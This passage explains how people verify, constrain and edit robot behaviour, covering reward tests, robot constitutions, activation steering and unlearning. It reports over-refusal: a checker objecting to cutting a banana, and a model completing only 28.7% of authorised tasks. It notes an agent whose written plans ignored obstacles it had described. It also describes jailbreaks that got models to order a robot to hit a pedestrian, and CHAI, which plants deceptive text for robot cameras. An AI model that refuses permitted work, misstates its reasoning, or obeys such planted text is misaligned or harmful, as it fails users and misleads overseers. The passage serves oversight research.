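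- The robot will work in the environment that the test covers.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. In a room with a laptop and no other electronics, a robot that avoids laptops and one that avoids all electronics behave identically, so both should pass. The guarantee no longer applies once someone brings in a phone. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the tests for every environment on a known list. A hospital could do this for its corridors and the equipment it expects to find there.

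They also prove that testing a rational robot in two specially built environments is enough to check it approximately across an infinite family of environments, provided they all share the same possible situations and the same reward. The result is interesting in theory, but no hospital could run such a test, because the tester would need to be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

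Corrections like "Don't spill on my laptop" are meant for cases where the assumption of shared features fails. Brown and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because there are methods, such as Bobu's, for detecting and teaching missing features. These methods help with faults the person has noticed, but they wouldn't have revealed that the phone feature was missing while the laptop was still on the table.

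Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch what the robot does, because a robot that gives way to a patient once may choose differently the next time in the same situation. An overseer faces this problem when the robot runs on a neural network without a readable reward. Brown and colleagues offer shortcuts for choosing which situations to test, but each can pass a robot that should fail.

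People rarely know their own reward exactly, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's choices between paths in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people produced a test that was right 72% of the time. A hospital relying on such a test would get the wrong verdict more than a quarter of the time, so it would need other evidence before releasing a robot onto a ward.

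The short tests would be most useful for catching changes in the robot's answers after a correction. Each correction through FLEX can alter the features, the code and the weights, so passing a test before a correction doesn't show that the robot would still pass it afterward. An overseer could save all three with the test questions and ask the same questions again after every correction. If a correction about coffee changed the robot's answer to a question about patients, the overseer could restore the saved version before the next delivery.

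## Written constitutions for robots run by language models

In FLEX, a nurse's sentence could change which features the reward contained, but the robot still learned the weights of those features from demonstrations. A robot constitution uses sentences more directly, as a written list of rules that a language model consults when it chooses or vets a robot's actions. A hospital could add a rule just by typing "stay at least one metre away from anyone using a walking frame".

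In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws are in English. Language models removed that obstacle. By 2024, a system called AutoRT had a language model use hand-written rules to criticise its own plans for a robot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated such rules automatically and compared 339 constitutions.

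### Where the text enters

Using a constitution requires no training. Software puts the text at the start of the model's prompt, followed by a camera image, a description of the situation and the instruction the robot is about to carry out. The model then answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, the instruction is for a robot cook to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model reports a violation, gives the fire hazard as the reason, cites the second rule and proposes turning the stove off first.

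Sermanet and colleagues argue that a written text is useful even if the model already has common sense. Models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may have learned little about safety, so a shared text gives them all the same standard. People can also read and change the text.

They recommend using a separate model as the checker, so that anyone who tricks the main model still has to trick the checker. They tested this on seven driving situations in which attackers had already tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as to hit a pedestrian. The checker caught all seven commands with several of the constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt included an instruction to reason first and a warning about tricks. Because all seven commands were dangerous, a checker that refused everything would also have had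 a perfect score.

A checker that uses the robot's cameras can also be deceived through them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that puts deceptive text where a robot's cameras will see it. On a ward, a printed notice on the wall might be enough to mislead the checker.

### From photographs to rules

The researchers generated most of their rules from pictures of accidents waiting to happen:

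1. They took a photograph of an ordinary home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator produced the new picture.
3. The vision-language model invented several situations to go with the picture, and good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
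4. In the same step, it wrote rules that would prevent the bad instructions.

One picture, with a chainsaw added to a table, led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Whether a robot may pick up the chainsaw depends on the invented situation. A demolition robot may do so to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table may not.

The method can also start from incident reports. Sermanet and colleagues used 338,265 reports from US emergency departments to write test questions, although the robot constitutions they tested came only from pictures. A hospital could generate rules from its own incident reports, but staff would probably not file a report each time a robot passed thirty centimetres from a patient. There might then be no rule against passing that close until somebody got hurt.

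This process yields thousands of rules, many of them duplicates. The most successful way to condense them was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it covered something new and didn't conflict ethically with the rules already there. Some odd rules still appeared, such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". That rule would prevent a delivery robot from opening doors on its own, though the researchers note that a healthcare establishment might want it. They insist that people review and edit a constitution before using it.

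### Amending a rule by counterexample

A fixed rule will eventually apply to a case its writer didn't foresee. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot surgeon that took it literally would refuse to perform a life-saving operation. Sermanet and colleagues use a language model to find such cases. The model invents a situation where the rule fails, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more. For the First Law, the amendment adds an exception, starting with "unless", that replaces the absolute ban with the idea of minimising harm.

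A hospital's rule about walking frames might develop like this:

| Counterexample | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | I should stay at least one metre away from anyone using a walking frame. |
| A seated patient asks for the cup on the robot's tray. | I should stay at least one metre away from anyone using a walking frame, unless they ask me to come closer. |
| A patient beckons in mid-step, and the robot would cut across the frame. | I should stay at least one metre away from anyone using a walking frame, unless they are seated and ask me to come closer. |
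| The corridor is too narrow to leave a metre. | I should stay at least one metre away from anyone using a walking frame, unless they are seated and ask me to come closer. If there isn't room, I should wait where I don't block the corridor. |

The final wording is better than the first, and a ward sister could still check it with a tape measure. But nothing in the procedure requires the rule to keep a measurable distance. To cover a fifth case, the model could just as easily write "I should keep a safe and respectful distance from people with limited mobility". That wording covers every case in the table, but an overseer could predict much less from it about where the robot will go. Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds, rules tended to be general and wordy, and different rules drifted towards similar broad concepts.

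Checking amendments also takes time. If each of ten rounds changed every rule in a constitution of 128 rules, somebody would have to approve 1,280 amendments. At a minute each, that would take about 21 hours.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measured

The researchers scored constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The questions come from the altered pictures, the injury reports, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The validation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. A constitution's score is the percentage of cases in which the model's verdict matches the human one.

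Each constitution has two scores, the second from a test in which a prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution strictly. This "adversary" mode is meant to show how much guidance the text provides by itself. A malicious reader and a kind one would understand "Do not exit the fenced area" the same way, but the meaning of "do what a good person would do" depends on who is reading.

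These are the main results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
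| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is well above the 58.6% without a constitution, but most of that gain comes from the adversary mode. The comparison in that mode is uneven because a model without a constitution has nothing to follow except the order to reverse its judgement.

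In normal mode, the constitution with the best average score gained only 4.1 points over having no constitution, and the 32 generated rules did worse than having none until the model had amended them. The constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, only 1.4 points below one of nearly 300,000 characters, which had the advantage of being the top scorer among 339 candidates on these same questions. When the model is well-behaved, its own judgement therefore accounts for most of the score.

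The winning constitution is also hard to use as an interface. It is about 50,000 words long and would take a ward manager more than three hours to read, and the researchers acknowledge that its length slows the model down. They suggest a shorter constitution of 32 rules, generated from science fiction and amended twice, which averages 82.3% and takes about eight minutes to read. For a hospital, a document that staff will read seems well worth the loss of two percentage points.

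### Whether an edit does what it should

Each amendment is an edit, so the table also gives some evidence about the effects of editing. Five rounds of amendment helped the 32 generated rules a lot, but a single round lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 69.7%. An overseer who read the exception for surgery would probably have approved it. The average may have dropped because "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgement than a flat prohibition does.

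The averages can also hide new errors. If an edit corrects thirty verdicts and makes twenty others wrong, the score goes up and nobody notices the twenty. An overseer needs a list of the instructions whose verdict changed. For the rule about walking frames, the list should contain only cases with walking frames.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) shows a good way to build such tests, although it covers software agents rather than robots. It creates four versions of each task by varying whether the task looks risky or routine and whether it is authorised. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks that looked routine, so a test of refusals alone would have made it look nearly perfect. However, it completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

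On the ward, in one version the robot would pass close to a patient using a walking frame in the corridor, which looks routine but isn't allowed. In another, it would approach a seated patient who has asked for her cup, which looks risky but is allowed. The amendment about seated patients should change the verdict on the second case but not the first.

A constitution can lead a model to object to harmless actions. Sermanet and colleagues tested a model with a generated constitution live, as it watched a person's camera feed on a video call. It correctly allowed the person to cut a banana and correctly objected to cutting a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. In other attempts it objected to cutting a banana because a banana is fragile, and to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing. The researchers count the banana objection as an error and the egg as a moral question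 on which people disagree. In both cases the user could tell from the cited rule which sentence to edit, a clear advantage over a bare refusal.

Some systems do better at completing harmless instructions. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RuleGraph, which stopped every attack in a test of 70 instructions and completed all 40 instructions in a separate test of harmless ones. With only 40 instructions, though, a planner that wrongly refuses 7% of harmless instructions would still have about a 5% chance of completing them all.

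A hospital can easily undo an edit to a constitution's text if it saves every version, but the same text can work differently with another model. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These questions had only 163 human labels, so each difference comes down to a few answers and could be chance. Even so, each saved version should record which model it was used with.

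### From an approved instruction to a movement

Judging an instruction correctly does not ensure that the robot will carry it out safely. "Take the breakfast tray to bed 12" violates no reasonable constitution, but the hospital robot can still pass thirty centimetres from a patient on the way. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly criticises safeguards that only block actions, because they end the task when triggered and handle hazards poorly when these arise while a robot follows a harmless instruction.

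*When the World Is the Test Suite* cites measurements of how common this is. A test called SafeVLA-Bench checked simulated robots against safety rules at every step. Policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of attempts. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

The second version of the ASIMOV benchmark comes closer to testing whether a written limit affects physical behaviour. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture of some objects and a sentence stating a robot's physical limit, such as the most its arms can lift. The models had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle, and pointing to any forbidden object counted as a violation. Models available in September 2025 broke the written limit in 38.6–75%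 of cases.

The same models recognised danger much better in written scenarios than in video. The three leading models identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but accuracy on video was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Like the eldercare robot's principle, a rule about walking frames doesn't help if the robot can't recognise a walking frame.

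Google DeepMind has since reported progress with Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026. The model plans a task and passes the movements to a separate vision-language-action model. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. They also say the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume work once the area is clear.

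*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This is closer to what an overseer needs than a test of how the model judges a picture, because it covers what the model does during a task.

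None of this shows how a robot's behavior changes when somebody edits a sentence in its constitution. A hospital would want a simple test that runs the same deliveries on a physical robot before and after one rule is changed, and measures the robot's distance from people each time. No such trial of a constitution seems to have been published. Giving language models more direct control of a physical robot can also be risky. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions an evaluation in which a leading model steered a robot's gripper itself, and the evaluators halted the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

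*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A hospital also could not simply install Google's model and write a constitution for it, because the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example.

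Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists a low-level system for avoiding collisions as one layer. The one-metre clearance around a walking frame probably belongs in a layer like that, where software can measure the distance many times a second. The constitution could then handle what is hard to measure, such as whether to enter a room where a patient is undressing.

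### Users who rank each other's needs

A constitution applies the same rules to everyone, but the people a robot serves may disagree about who should come first. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) give each user an ethical profile that ranks from 1 to 5 the reasons for giving someone precedence. When a second user interrupts a task, the robot simulates a negotiation between the two profiles.

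In their example, a robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a toilet. Bob, who is elderly, asks to be shown to the pharmacy. Their profiles are:

| Give precedence to people | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| who are elderly | 2 | 4 |
| who are disabled | 2 | 3 |
| in urgent need | 3 | 3 |
| with a health condition | 5 | 3 |
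| with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot makes an offer on behalf of one user and evaluates it with the other user's ranks. It reveals one more fact about the person each time, to limit how much private information enters the negotiation:

1. Bob's offer reveals that he is elderly. Alice's profile gives this 2 points, against 4 + 3 = 7 for her own situation, so the robot rejects the offer.
2. Alice's offer reveals that she has a small child. Bob's profile gives this 5 points, against 4 for being elderly, so the robot accepts and stays with Alice.

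If neither side accepts, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and emergencies override the negotiation.

The ranks are easy to read, but their effects under this procedure are less obvious. If Bob lowered his rank for small children from 5 to 4, Alice's offer would only equal his own claim. He would have nothing left to reveal, so the negotiation would end without agreement. The robot would still stay with Alice, but only because she came first. Yet Bob's own profile would favour her by 7 points to 4 if it also counted her urgent need.

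Adding up points has the same drawback as the penalties in the nurse-scheduling program, which is that lower-ranked factors can together outweigh a higher-ranked one. Alice ranks health conditions above everything else. But if Bob had a health condition instead of being elderly, her profile would give him 5 points and still give her own child and urgent need a combined 7.

Users can set their ranks when they register, or start from default values that the robot adapts over time. Reichert and colleagues also suggest learning ranks from users' feedback, but their evaluation doesn't test this. The evaluation used ten fictional users and a simulated robot. For each of the 45 pairs of users, the researchers worked out by hand the right result when either user interrupts the other, and the robot's decisions matched theirs in all 90 cases. Each decision took between one and about 1.6 seconds, including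 about one second of start-up time.

This shows that the software follows its own procedure. The outcomes were also the same whichever user interrupted. First come, first served would favour whoever the robot was already helping, so the identical outcomes suggest that the test included few real disagreements. Real users may feel differently about their ranks once a robot has left them waiting. The researchers name studies with real people as a next step.

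The privacy measures make oversight harder because the robot deletes a user's data when the negotiation or the task ends. An overseer who received Bob's complaint the next day might be unable to reconstruct the decision. A hospital could keep a short record of the points and the result without the medical details behind them.

### What a written reason is worth

Language models can also generate explanations for their outputs. The checker in Sermanet and colleagues' system gives a reason and cites a rule. Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason in writing about a robot's limits before answering, and call the result "interpretable and transparent". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises a robot that can explain its approach while it acts and that users can redirect in ordinary language. An overseer would want to use such text to find out what a robot has learned.

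The shopping robot's explanations were trustworthy because the program derived them from the formulas that chose its actions. A language model's explanations have no such guarantee. In the stove example, the model writes its verdict before its reason, so the written reason can't have produced the verdict, although it may still explain the verdict correctly. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it. Jindal and colleagues found that all the models they tested did better on safety when they were allowed more reasoning. Such reasoning is useful, but it may not mention everything that influenced the answer.

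Evidence from robots is scarce. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one agent that wrote about the obstacles in front of it and then produced plans that ignored them. An overseer who read only the text would have expected the robot to avoid the obstacles. One agent's behavior doesn't show how common the problem is.

In some systems, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, one model plans and another moves the robot. The planner can write that the robot will keep clear of patients, but the second model determines the path, so the design allows a gap between what the planner writes and how the robot moves.

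Written reasons are still useful as leads because an overseer can test them. If the robot gives a walking frame as its reason for stopping, the overseer can rerun the scene without the frame. If the robot still stops, it had some other reason. If the robot writes that it will keep a metre of clearance, the overseer can measure the gap.

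## Reading and steering the inside of a neural policy

A constitution can stop a bad instruction, but the robot's movements often come from a vision-language-action model, which stores everything it has learned in its weights. If those weights make the hospital robot pass thirty centimetres from patients, an overseer has no sentence to edit or list of features to read. Researchers retrain such models on new recordings, and they are also trying to find where a behaviour is encoded in the network and change it there.

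These methods work mainly with the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as it processes a camera image and an instruction. Activations change with the scene, while the network's weights stay fixed. Activation steering changes the activations while the robot runs, without changing the weights.

### Turning up "slow"

The earliest steering method for these models comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, work on the feed-forward layers, whose output for an input *x* is a weighted sum:

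FFN(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)*w*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*w*₂ + … + *f*ₘ(*x*)*w*ₘ

Each *w* is a fixed list of numbers called a value vector, and each *f*(*x*) is an activation that determines how much of that vector goes into the sum. Vision-language-action models start out as models that output words, so researchers can compare a value vector with the model's vocabulary and list the words that match it best. One vector's top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The researchers counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 words followed a common pattern. Such vectors were about as common after robot training as before, even though the trained model outputs only movements.

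To steer the robot, the researchers choose a set *S* of vectors whose words relate to one idea, such as "slow", and hold their activations at a fixed value α:

FFN_steered(*x*) = FFN(*x*) + Σ (α − *f*ᵢ(*x*))*w*ᵢ, summed over the vectors in *S*

Suppose a "slow" vector has an activation of 0.5 in some corridor. Fixing that activation at α = 10 adds 9.5 times the vector to the layer's output, and the later layers compute the robot's movement from the changed output. An overseer can undo this immediately by releasing the activation.

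Häon and colleagues first steered OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, on ten simulated tasks. The gripper moved about 28% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the choice of vector made almost no difference. "Up" vectors worked mainly through the later layers, with an average displacement of 0.086 when the researchers steered only those layers and 0.007 when they steered only the early ones.

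They then tried a smaller model, π0-FAST, on a physical arm. They trained it on their own recordings, in which they varied how high the arm lifted a toy penguin and how fast it carried a toy seal. Over ten attempts each, steering toward "low" gave the lowest paths and steering toward "slow" gave the slowest movements. Steering toward "high" or "fast" looked much like no steering, perhaps because the model already represents its normal movement as high and fast. Steering worked better than adding the same word to the instruction, and random vectors had little effect.

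The test of "slow" showed that steering changed the arm's planned movements, but not that the arm could finish the job at the slower speed. To compare all the versions in the same situations, the researchers had the arm carry out only the unsteered movements while the software calculated what each steered version would have done next.

"Slow" would also be a crude correction for the hospital robot. The activation stays fixed whatever the cameras show, so the robot would move slowly down empty corridors too. At half its usual speed it would carry a quarter of the energy into a collision, but it would still pass thirty centimetres from the patient and spend twice as long beside her. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They also warn that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so an overseer would have to check the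 control again after every retraining.

Engineers can also build a direction from examples instead of words. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, study models that predict future video along with the robot's actions. They record pairs of runs that differ in one respect, such as whether the camera image is clean or noisy, and average the differences in activation to get a direction *a*. The simplest steering replaces the activation *x* with *x* + γ*a*, where γ sets the strength. A hospital could in principle do the same with pairs of runs in which the robot passes people at a wide or a close distance.

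A fixed push can overshoot, so Hong and colleagues add feedback, which measures how far the activation is from a target and corrects the difference. If the target strength is 8 and the current strength is 7, a fixed push of 5 gives 12, while feedback aims to add about 1. They also check in advance whether activations from the two kinds of run form separate groups. The groups were clearly separate in two models and barely separate in a third, which correctly predicted where steering would work. The same check would be sensible before giving a ward manager a slider for a robot's distance from patients. However, the study aimed to help robots cope with noise and displaced cameras, not to change how they treat people.

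### What a readout can miss

Each word list describes a single value vector, but a network can spread an idea across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find these combinations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them above zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those few. Because so few entries are used each time, many of them match something recognisable, such as a gripper closing. Researchers call these entries sparse features. They are patterns inside the network, unlike the features in a reward function.

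Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models and found 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. To test whether the autoencoders kept the information the robots needed, they replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then let the robot attempt its tasks in simulation. One type of autoencoder processed each position in the planned sequence of actions separately, and another used the average over all positions.

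| Model | Success, separate positions | Success, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

In π0.5, an earlier relative of the laundry-folding model, averaging erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The usual measure of accuracy did not reflect this loss, because the averaged autoencoder still accounted for more than 95% of the variation in its data. The way the summary goes back into the model also matters, since the collapse in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers used the summary to adjust the original activations instead of replacing them.

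A hospital screen based on averaged activations might correctly show that a patient is nearby but not whether the robot is approaching her or moving away. Before relying on it, engineers should put the averaged activations back into the model and check whether the robot still works.

Removing a clearly labelled feature may also have no effect. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single sparse feature changed nothing in 28–92% of the concept and task combinations they tried, probably because the networks store concepts redundantly. But in most of the movement-producing layers of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of such removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. If an overseer deleted a feature labelled "close to person", the robot could behave exactly as before or become unable to deliver a tray.

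Probes have a similar weakness. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the type of prompt, from a network's activations. It can detect information that does not control what the robot does. Grant and colleagues' probes identified the type of prompt with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally. A probe could therefore correctly detect an instruction to keep away from a patient when the robot is about to crowd her.

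Another of their experiments is relevant to what a readout refers to. They recorded activations from the late layers of π0.5 during one task and inserted them while the robot was attempting a different task in another scene. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts. In tests with a physical arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even when nothing was there to grasp.

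Without the inserted activations, the arm found the moved object, so the policy as a whole uses its cameras. But those late layers seem to encode locations rather than objects. In the hospital, an activation that seems to encode "give way to patients" might instead encode "swing wide beside the lift", because patients happened to stand there in the recordings. Staging the same encounter in another corridor would show which one it encodes.

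A study from October 2026 shows that the cheaper ways of tracing a decision also need checking. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They replaced words with synonyms or broader terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or removed the instruction altogether. To see which layers mattered, they used activation patching:

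1. They ran the model with the original instruction and saved its activations.
2. They ran it again with the altered instruction.
3. In that second run, they restored the saved activations in one layer and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

This takes an extra run for every layer, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the result from the model's gradients instead. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, where some estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign. An overseer therefore can't assume that a tool that works on one robot will work on another.

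In GR00T, reversing a direction in the instruction also had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement, while barely changing the overall pattern of activations. A monitor that flagged only large changes in activations could therefore miss the difference between passing a patient on the left and on the right. Wulff and Cangelosi compared predictions with recorded demonstrations and did not let the robots act. Their results show that the wording influences the predicted movement, but not that the models interpret it correctly.

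### Edits that stay in the weights

Steering works only while someone keeps altering the activations. A lasting correction has to change the weights, usually through fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples such as recorded corrections. Engineers can confine the change to an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so adapters suit corrections that an overseer may want to reverse.

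Sparse features can guide such an edit. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked on a common fault in which a robot closes its gripper on empty air, then carries nothing to the destination and puts it down. They sorted the robot's attempts into clean successes, failures with this fault and other failures. For each sparse feature they averaged the peak activation within each group and calculated:

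score = faulty failures − ½ × (clean successes + other failures)

A feature that averages 6 in faulty failures, 1 in clean successes and 2 in other failures scores 4.5. The researchers combined this score with others to find five features linked to the fault, and chose another five linked to success. They then trained an adapter to lower the first five and raise the other five.

Across two simulated benchmarks, the share of attempts with the fault fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. In 50 attempts with a physical arm, clean successes rose by 20 percentage points. Gradient ascent, a blunter method that trains the model to get the bad examples wrong, made the fault more common and cut overall success from 26% to zero on one benchmark and from about 42% to 5% on the other.

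The guided edit also did some damage. Of the task attempts and individual steps that had gone well before, 89% still went well afterwards. If the hospital robot got worse to the same degree, it would fail about five of the fifty deliveries it used to complete each day. As with an edit to a constitution, an overseer would need to see the individual cases as well as the average.

Lee and colleagues call their method unlearning, a term for removing the influence of particular data or a particular behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) use unlearning to remove unwanted responses to instructions, such as picking up a red cup when asked for the blue one. They argue that such a response can come from the part of the model that processes images, the part that connects images to words, or the part that chooses actions, so their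 method trains adapters in all three.

They also checked what happens after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so a model fits on a smaller computer. The table gives results for OpenVLA on recordings from real robots. Violations are unsafe or forbidden responses to the prompts the edit was meant to neutralise.

| Method | Task success | Violations | Violations after 4-bit quantization |
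|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 16% |
| Preference-based unlearning | 74% | 8% | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 8% |

Compressing the model partly reversed the edit, so some of the removed behaviour came back without any new training. A hospital that tested the full-sized model and then installed a compressed one would be relying on a test of a different model. Even VLA-Forget lowered accuracy by 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the actions it was supposed to preserve. Ranjan and Polyzou don't claim that it guarantees erasure, and they warn that repeated edits could gradually make the robot's actions less reliable.

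### Removing one person's corrections

Suppose one porter's corrections taught the hospital robot to pass close to patients, and the hospital wants to remove his influence but keep everyone else's. Deleting his recordings may not be enough, because the other porters were correcting a robot whose behavior he had already changed.

*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies this problem in simulation. In one task, a robot carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall, and three scripted users with different preferences take turns correcting it. Because the users are scripted, the researchers could rerun the whole history without one of them to get the robot that would have existed had that user never taken part. They judged each removal method by how closely it reproduced this robot.

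When users took over the controls completely, restoring the version saved before the unwanted user's first session and repeating everyone else's sessions in their original order worked best. The result was as close to the target as random variation in training allows. Mixing the remaining corrections together and retraining in one pass was less accurate, and the result was on average 1.3 times that variation away from the target. Mixing loses the order of the sessions, and the latest sessions have the most influence.

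Nudges were harder to remove. When a user only pushes the robot part of the way towards the movement they want, the system records:

recorded action = (1 − *s*) × robot's action + *s* × user's action

With *s* = 0.3, the recorded correction is 70% the robot's own action, which earlier users had shaped. If a colleague taught the robot to pass close to a patient, a careful porter who nudges it slightly away also records most of that close pass. No tested method recovered the target robot from nudges between 20% and 60% of the way.

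The hospital could also leave the old training in place and let the remaining porters correct the robot until the habit fades. In the simulation, a habit that all the remaining users opposed shrank to 15% of its original size and stayed there, because the system kept reusing the removed user's old corrections in training. After the researchers deleted those corrections, the habit shrank to 2%.

Pathak and Krishna also describe a tidier arrangement, in which each user has an adapter trained only on that user's sessions. Removing a user's influence then just requires deleting their adapter, though this also discards anything useful they taught the robot.

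A hospital would need a log from the first day of deployment to repeat the training sessions in order while leaving out one person's corrections. For each session, the log must record who made the corrections, what they were, what the robot would have done without them, the random seed and number of steps used in training, and a copy of the policy from before the session. The log is less useful for finding out who taught the robot a habit. Analyzing it identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85–95% of runs, but with six users who simply had different preferences, ranking their influence this way was no better than counting their corrections.

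### When a repaired robot still carries the old lesson

After unlearning a behaviour, a robot can pass a practical test and still differ from one that never learned it. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a physical arm on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup. Thirty of them taught it to let go in the wrong place, which knocked the cup over. They then tried to make the arm's policy unlearn those 30 and compared the results with policies retrained on the other 100.

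One edit trained the policy to copy the good demonstrations at the moments where the good and bad ones diverged. The edited robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 for a retrained one. However, its planned movements at those moments had shifted only about a quarter of the way toward those of the retrained policies. A statistical test for whether a policy had trained on the thirty bad demonstrations still identified them perfectly, scoring 1.000, compared with an average of 0.639 for policies that had never seen them.

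Gradient ascent produced the opposite result. At one setting it lowered the test score to 0.650, so the traces seemed to have gone, but it moved the robot's behaviour further from that of the retrained policies. When Li and colleagues considered movements and traces together, every edited policy of this type that they checked was further from the norm than any of the 19 retrained ones.

Which result matters depends on why the hospital wants the removal. If a porter has withdrawn consent for the use of his recordings, the remaining traces matter. If the recordings were dangerous, the hospital mostly cares about how the robot behaves. Succeeding in 18 of 20 trials is weak evidence that it behaves safely, since a robot with a true success rate of 70% would do at least as well about 4% of the time. The remaining gap in the planned movements is another reason to test the robot in situations outside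 the original trials.

### From "slow" to "give way"

None of these studies has located or edited a norm about how to treat people. Grant and colleagues compare six earlier attempts to steer vision-language-action models, with targets such as speed, lifting height, object choice, the gripper and general task success. The nearest case is one example in *VLA-Forget*, in which the edited model stops responding to an instruction that targets a human. Ranjan and Polyzou don't measure how often the edit works. The instruction in their example is also harmful, whereas the hospital robot crowds patients while following a harmless one.

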